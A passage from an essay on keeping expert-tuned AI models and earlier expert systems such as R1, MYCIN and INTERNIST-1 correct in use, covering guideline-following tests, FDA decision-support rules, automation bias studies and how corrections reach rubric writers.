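Giving the model an updated document works only if the model follows the document when it contradicts what the model learned. In the hint experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, ChatGPT usually chose a wrong option when a line in the prompt named it as correct, and in most of those cases it must have given up an answer it would otherwise have got right. This is encouraging, because a model that abandons correct knowledge so readily should usually abandon outdated knowledge too.

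However, a hint that names the answer is much easier to follow than a guideline. To use a guideline, the model or the software around it has to find the right page, recognize that it applies to this patient, and work out what it implies. Color Health's program for cancer tests worked from the published guidelines, and a doctor still had to correct some of its recommendations on points of clinical judgment. Also, nobody had trained the models in the hint experiment to give the wrong answers that the hints steered them away from or towards. A model that has been rewarded for recommending paracetamol on hundreds of prompts may be harder to steer away from that advice.

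A company can measure whether a model follows the guideline it is given instead of what it learned in training. It could deliberately change a dose or a drug in a guideline, give the model that guideline with a set of questions, and count how often the answers follow the altered text. The model can't have learned the altered version, so an answer that matches it must have come from the document. Running the same test before and after training on the rubrics would show whether that training made the model less likely to follow the document. The test has to be kept well away from real patients.

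The criteria can also encourage the habit. Instead of giving 3 points for naming paracetamol, an expert could put a guideline in the prompt and give 3 points for recommending the painkiller that the guideline recommends. If different prompts contain different versions of the guideline, the model can't reliably earn the points by remembering one drug. The criterion stays correct when the advice changes, because the drug's name is in the guideline instead of the criterion. PROSE's developers got a similar benefit by keeping product descriptions separate from the program that used them.

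The maintenance then moves to the documents. Models' readiness to follow a wrong hint suggests that they would follow an outdated guideline just as readily, and they might not mention the source of the advice in their explanations. A hospital that leaves last year's edition in the folder with the new one has the problem that AT&T had with its spreadsheets. Somebody has to remove the old edition, check that the software finds the new one, and test the model with a few questions on which the two editions differ.

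## Who supervised the systems in use, and who answered for them?

Before anyone can correct a rule or remove an outdated guideline, somebody has to notice a wrong answer and tell a person who can fix it. When R1 passed its test in November 1979, nobody at Digital had this job. McDermott recalls that for a year the company had thought almost entirely about whether R1 could configure computers, and very little about how its factories would use the program.

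### R1's supervisor

At Digital's assembly plants, technical editors worked out how to configure each order and gave their diagrams to the technicians who built the machine. When R1 began to produce the diagrams, the technical editor for the type of computer it configured became its "supervisor", who checked the diagrams and passed the correct ones to the technicians. At first, an engineer, Vaidis Mongirdas, fixed mistakes in the component descriptions, and McDermott fixed mistakes in the rules on his monthly visits.

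During 1980, Digital hired a group of 12 to look after R1. It had a manager, three people who collected data about components, five who maintained and extended the rules, and three who worked on "process development", which meant getting information to flow between the departments that dealt with R1. One of the first things the process staff did was to introduce a form for reporting problems:

1. A supervisor who thought R1 had configured an order wrongly filled in the form and sent it to the group.
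2. Mongirdas decided whether the configuration really was wrong and, if so, why.
3. The data staff corrected component descriptions, and the maintainers corrected or added rules. The process staff dealt with badly entered orders and with complaints that turned out to be mistaken.

The supervisors sent in forms for about 40 per cent of orders. Roughly two fifths of the forms were about badly entered orders or were mistaken, so they called for no repair to R1. Without Mongirdas's check, a maintainer might have "fixed" rules that were already right. The rest were very useful and led to about 100 new rules by the end of the year.

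The supervisors were well placed to catch mistakes, because they had configured the same computers themselves and saw the diagrams before anybody used them. R1 made many mistakes in this period, so without the supervisors the technicians would have started building a lot of faulty machines. The experts, the maintainers and the factories all belonged to Digital, so the company that paid for a wrong configuration could also correct the rule behind it.

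McDermott writes that the AI work took less effort than helping a growing number of people at Digital understand why a program like R1 required a different attitude from ordinary software. In 1981, McDermott still worried that some of R1's supporters expected it to be finished and free of bugs one day, when it would always make some mistakes, as human experts do.

Polit explains in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the maintainers were engineers with no expertise in AI, and that they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over the program. Digital later set up a 14-week course for such staff, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

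### Why systems fell out of use

Many expert systems didn't last long enough to need this kind of care. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) checked by telephone what had become of systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

Gill concluded that so many systems were short-lived mainly because of what seemed to be managerial problems, not poor technical performance or disappointing economic results. Users didn't accept the system, the company couldn't keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder and colleagues, 2002) describes a product-packaging program that fits this pattern. It had clear benefits, but the group using it went back to its old way of working.

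I would expect people to find it easier to blame management than their own program.

That may have influenced some of the answers Gill received, and technical and organisational causes are often hard to separate. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed eight systems they had helped develop at Nokia. One configured several hundred telephone exchange deliveries, and Nokia stopped using it when that business shrank. Another, for designing cables, never got beyond limited use. Its rules couldn't produce enough different designs, and engineers found its proposals too clumsy to correct by hand. A survey would record the engineers' reluctance as a lack of user acceptance, but the cause was technical.

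### The Greek oracle

MYCIN never entered routine care. Its builders set out nine steps for developing an expert system. The fourth was a formal test of the system's advice, and the fifth was a test of whether users would accept the system. MYCIN did well on the fourth step, but according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, essentially no expert system had been formally tested on the fifth.

No study established why hospitals didn't adopt MYCIN, but there were obvious practical obstacles. A doctor had to sit at a terminal and type answers to dozens of questions, many about facts already in the patient's notes. MYCIN's builders warned that a system that takes too much of the user's time may fail even if it is excellent in every other way. MYCIN also needed upkeep, but as a university research project it had no team comparable to Digital's group of 12.

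In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Miller and Masarie, who had worked on the internal medicine diagnosis program INTERNIST-1, put part of the blame on the style of consultation. The physician brought a case to the program, answered its questions and waited for a diagnosis, like a visitor to an oracle. According to Shortliffe's summary in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, they argued that this approach wasted physicians' skill at observing patients and gave them too little control over how they used the program's knowledge.

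A consultation with INTERNIST-1 typically took 60 to 90 minutes, because the physician had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 findings and then watch it work. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls the team realising that physicians facing a hard case usually need help with only part of the diagnosis.

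The team therefore turned INTERNIST-1's knowledge into a set of tools called QMR, which answered narrower questions in seconds or minutes. A physician could enter a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and mild anaemia, and get a ranked list of 135 possibilities with an infection of the heart valves at the top. The physician could also propose a diagnosis and have QMR list the findings it explained, the expected findings that were absent, and those still worth checking. This second tool made it easy to find reasons to doubt a diagnosis, whereas a system that only gives a verdict mainly encourages the physician to accept it.

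Miller and Masarie drew on their own experience rather than an experiment comparing the two styles. Giving physicians more control also didn't make QMR a standard part of medicine. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, acknowledged that no single diagnostic system was widely used, although many simpler ones were.

With a language model, a doctor does much less typing and can steer the conversation. But the doctor can also paste in a patient's notes and ask for the diagnosis, which is a much faster version of the oracle model.

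### Room for a competent human

American regulators also had to decide how far to rely on the doctor. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 1989 draft policy on medical software exempted programs from the rules for medical devices if they allowed "competent human intervention" before they affected a patient, according to Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996). MYCIN would presumably have been exempt, since a doctor read its advice before prescribing anything.

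The FDA was reconsidering this policy by 1996, and later gave up on a single policy for all medical software as impractical, according to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*. But the idea survived in a law that Congress passed in 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
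- It works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as studies and guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) found helpful clarifications in the first version but no fundamental deregulation. The 2022 guidance had required software to give more than one option, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate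 and the software meets the other conditions.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives an example that is close to MYCIN. The program in the example recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. MYCIN would also have had a good case for meeting the fourth condition, because a doctor could type WHY and HOW to see the rules behind its advice. But the FDA holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. Meningitis is urgent, so the part of MYCIN that advised on it would probably count as a device today.

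An expert-tuned model that advises on decisions that aren't urgent could fall outside the device rules, even though nobody can trace its answers the way a doctor could trace MYCIN's. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they relied on, and what information about the patient is missing. It also says that it helps to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, but a model's explanation of its own answer doesn't reliably show this. A doctor reviewing one recommendation mainly needs good grounds for it, though, and a link to the right page of a current guideline may be more useful than an account of the computation. The record of how the model reached its answer matters more to someone trying to repair the model.

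The exemption covers only software that advises professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, so a product designed to answer the daughter's question about ibuprofen would not qualify. The FDA might choose not to enforce its requirements against such a product under other policies.

The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The nonbinding guidance says some developers may need to test whether their design works for users, but it doesn't recommend that every developer show that doctors actually catch wrong advice.

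### Do professionals catch wrong advice?

The FDA discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, and says it increases when people have to act quickly. Cooley points out that the FDA cites only a 2004 aerospace paper as support, but there is newer evidence from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3 per cent.

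Those scores cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three that the researchers did not alter, the difference on the other three would be about 23 points. So physicians who knew a good deal about AI still missed many of the errors. The trial was small and had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall but produced a 7 per cent rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. This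 only partly supports the FDA's view, and it suggests that more time isn't enough to make a professional a reliable check.

Professionals may also become worse at the job they are supposed to be checking. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the fall. Still, R1's first supervisors had learned to configure computers by doing it, and a successor who had only ever checked R1's diagrams might have caught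 fewer mistakes.

How an organisation introduces a tool can also make a difference. In the Nairobi study at Penda Health, OpenAI's tool showed a red warning for the most serious problems. Early on, 35 to 40 per cent of visits by clinicians with the tool ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians, measured how they used the tool and gave them feedback, and the share fell to about 20 per cent. It stayed at about 40 per cent among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. Penda's coaching, measurement and feedback were much the same kind of work as process development at Digital.

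A company can't judge its reviewers by how often they correct the model. Suppose a reviewer corrects 12 answers out of 1,000. The model may have made 12 mistakes, or it may have made 40, of which the reviewer missed 28.

The company could measure what share of mistakes the reviewer catches by planting wrong answers in past cases, where no patient is at risk. If the reviewer catches 15 out of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 30 per cent, so 12 corrections of the model's own mistakes suggest that it made about 40. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the model's own.

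### The people who write the criteria

Even when a professional catches a mistake, the correction may never reach the person who wrote the relevant criterion. R1's supervisors could send a form to people who worked for the same company and could edit the rules. A hospital that buys a product built on an expert-tuned model may be several contracts away from anyone who could do that:

| Task | R1 at Digital | A hospital with a bought-in model |
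|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | A former configurer | The doctor who asked for it |
| Finding the cause | An engineer who could see the order, the rules and the component data | The supplier, which may not be allowed to see the patient's record |
| Correcting the system | Five rule maintainers | The AI company, by changing the criteria and training again |
| Asking an expert what a rule or criterion meant | A colleague at Digital | A contractor who may have left the project |

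Katya, the writer who worked on a Mercor project, could not see what the client's model did with her criteria. If one of them rewarded bad advice, a user's complaint would have had to pass through the AI company and Mercor to reach her. She also could not see the model's mistakes, which might have reminded her of criteria she had left out, as R1's mistakes reminded its experts of what they had omitted.

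The work can also end abruptly. In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in *WIRED* that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who rated and improved the answers of Google's AI products, many of them highly qualified, amid a dispute over pay and working conditions. Their job wasn't quite the same as writing rubrics, but a company that depends on temporary experts to write rubrics could lose them in the same way. Gill found that losing developers was one of the main reasons expert systems fell out of use, and a criterion is similarly harder to maintain when its author has left without recording the reason for it.

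Miller complains that in medical computing an expert committee too often settles a system's contents, which then hardly change until the committee meets again. Rubrics that contractors write once and never revisit have the same weakness. Miller recommends collecting problems from both the system's logs and interviews with users, because neither gives a complete picture, and assigning each problem to a knowledgeable person with a deadline.

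The INTERNIST-1 team did this for individual cases. When the program missed a diagnosis that a biopsy or autopsy had confirmed, the physician in charge of its knowledge carried out an "autopsy on the system" to see whether a gap in that knowledge was responsible. An AI company could pay some of its criteria writers to do the same with mistakes that users report, after removing the patients' details. It would learn more if the writers could see the prompt, the model's full answer and the professional's correction.

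A client that helps set its own criteria is in a better position. Through Microsoft's tuning service, for example, EY's tax specialists could help write the criteria and later see the answers their colleagues get. That would restore much of the connection Digital had, provided somebody sorts the complaints. If each of the 75,000 staff due to receive EY's tax adviser sent in one complaint a month, there would be about 3,500 to sort every working day, and some would be about correct answers.
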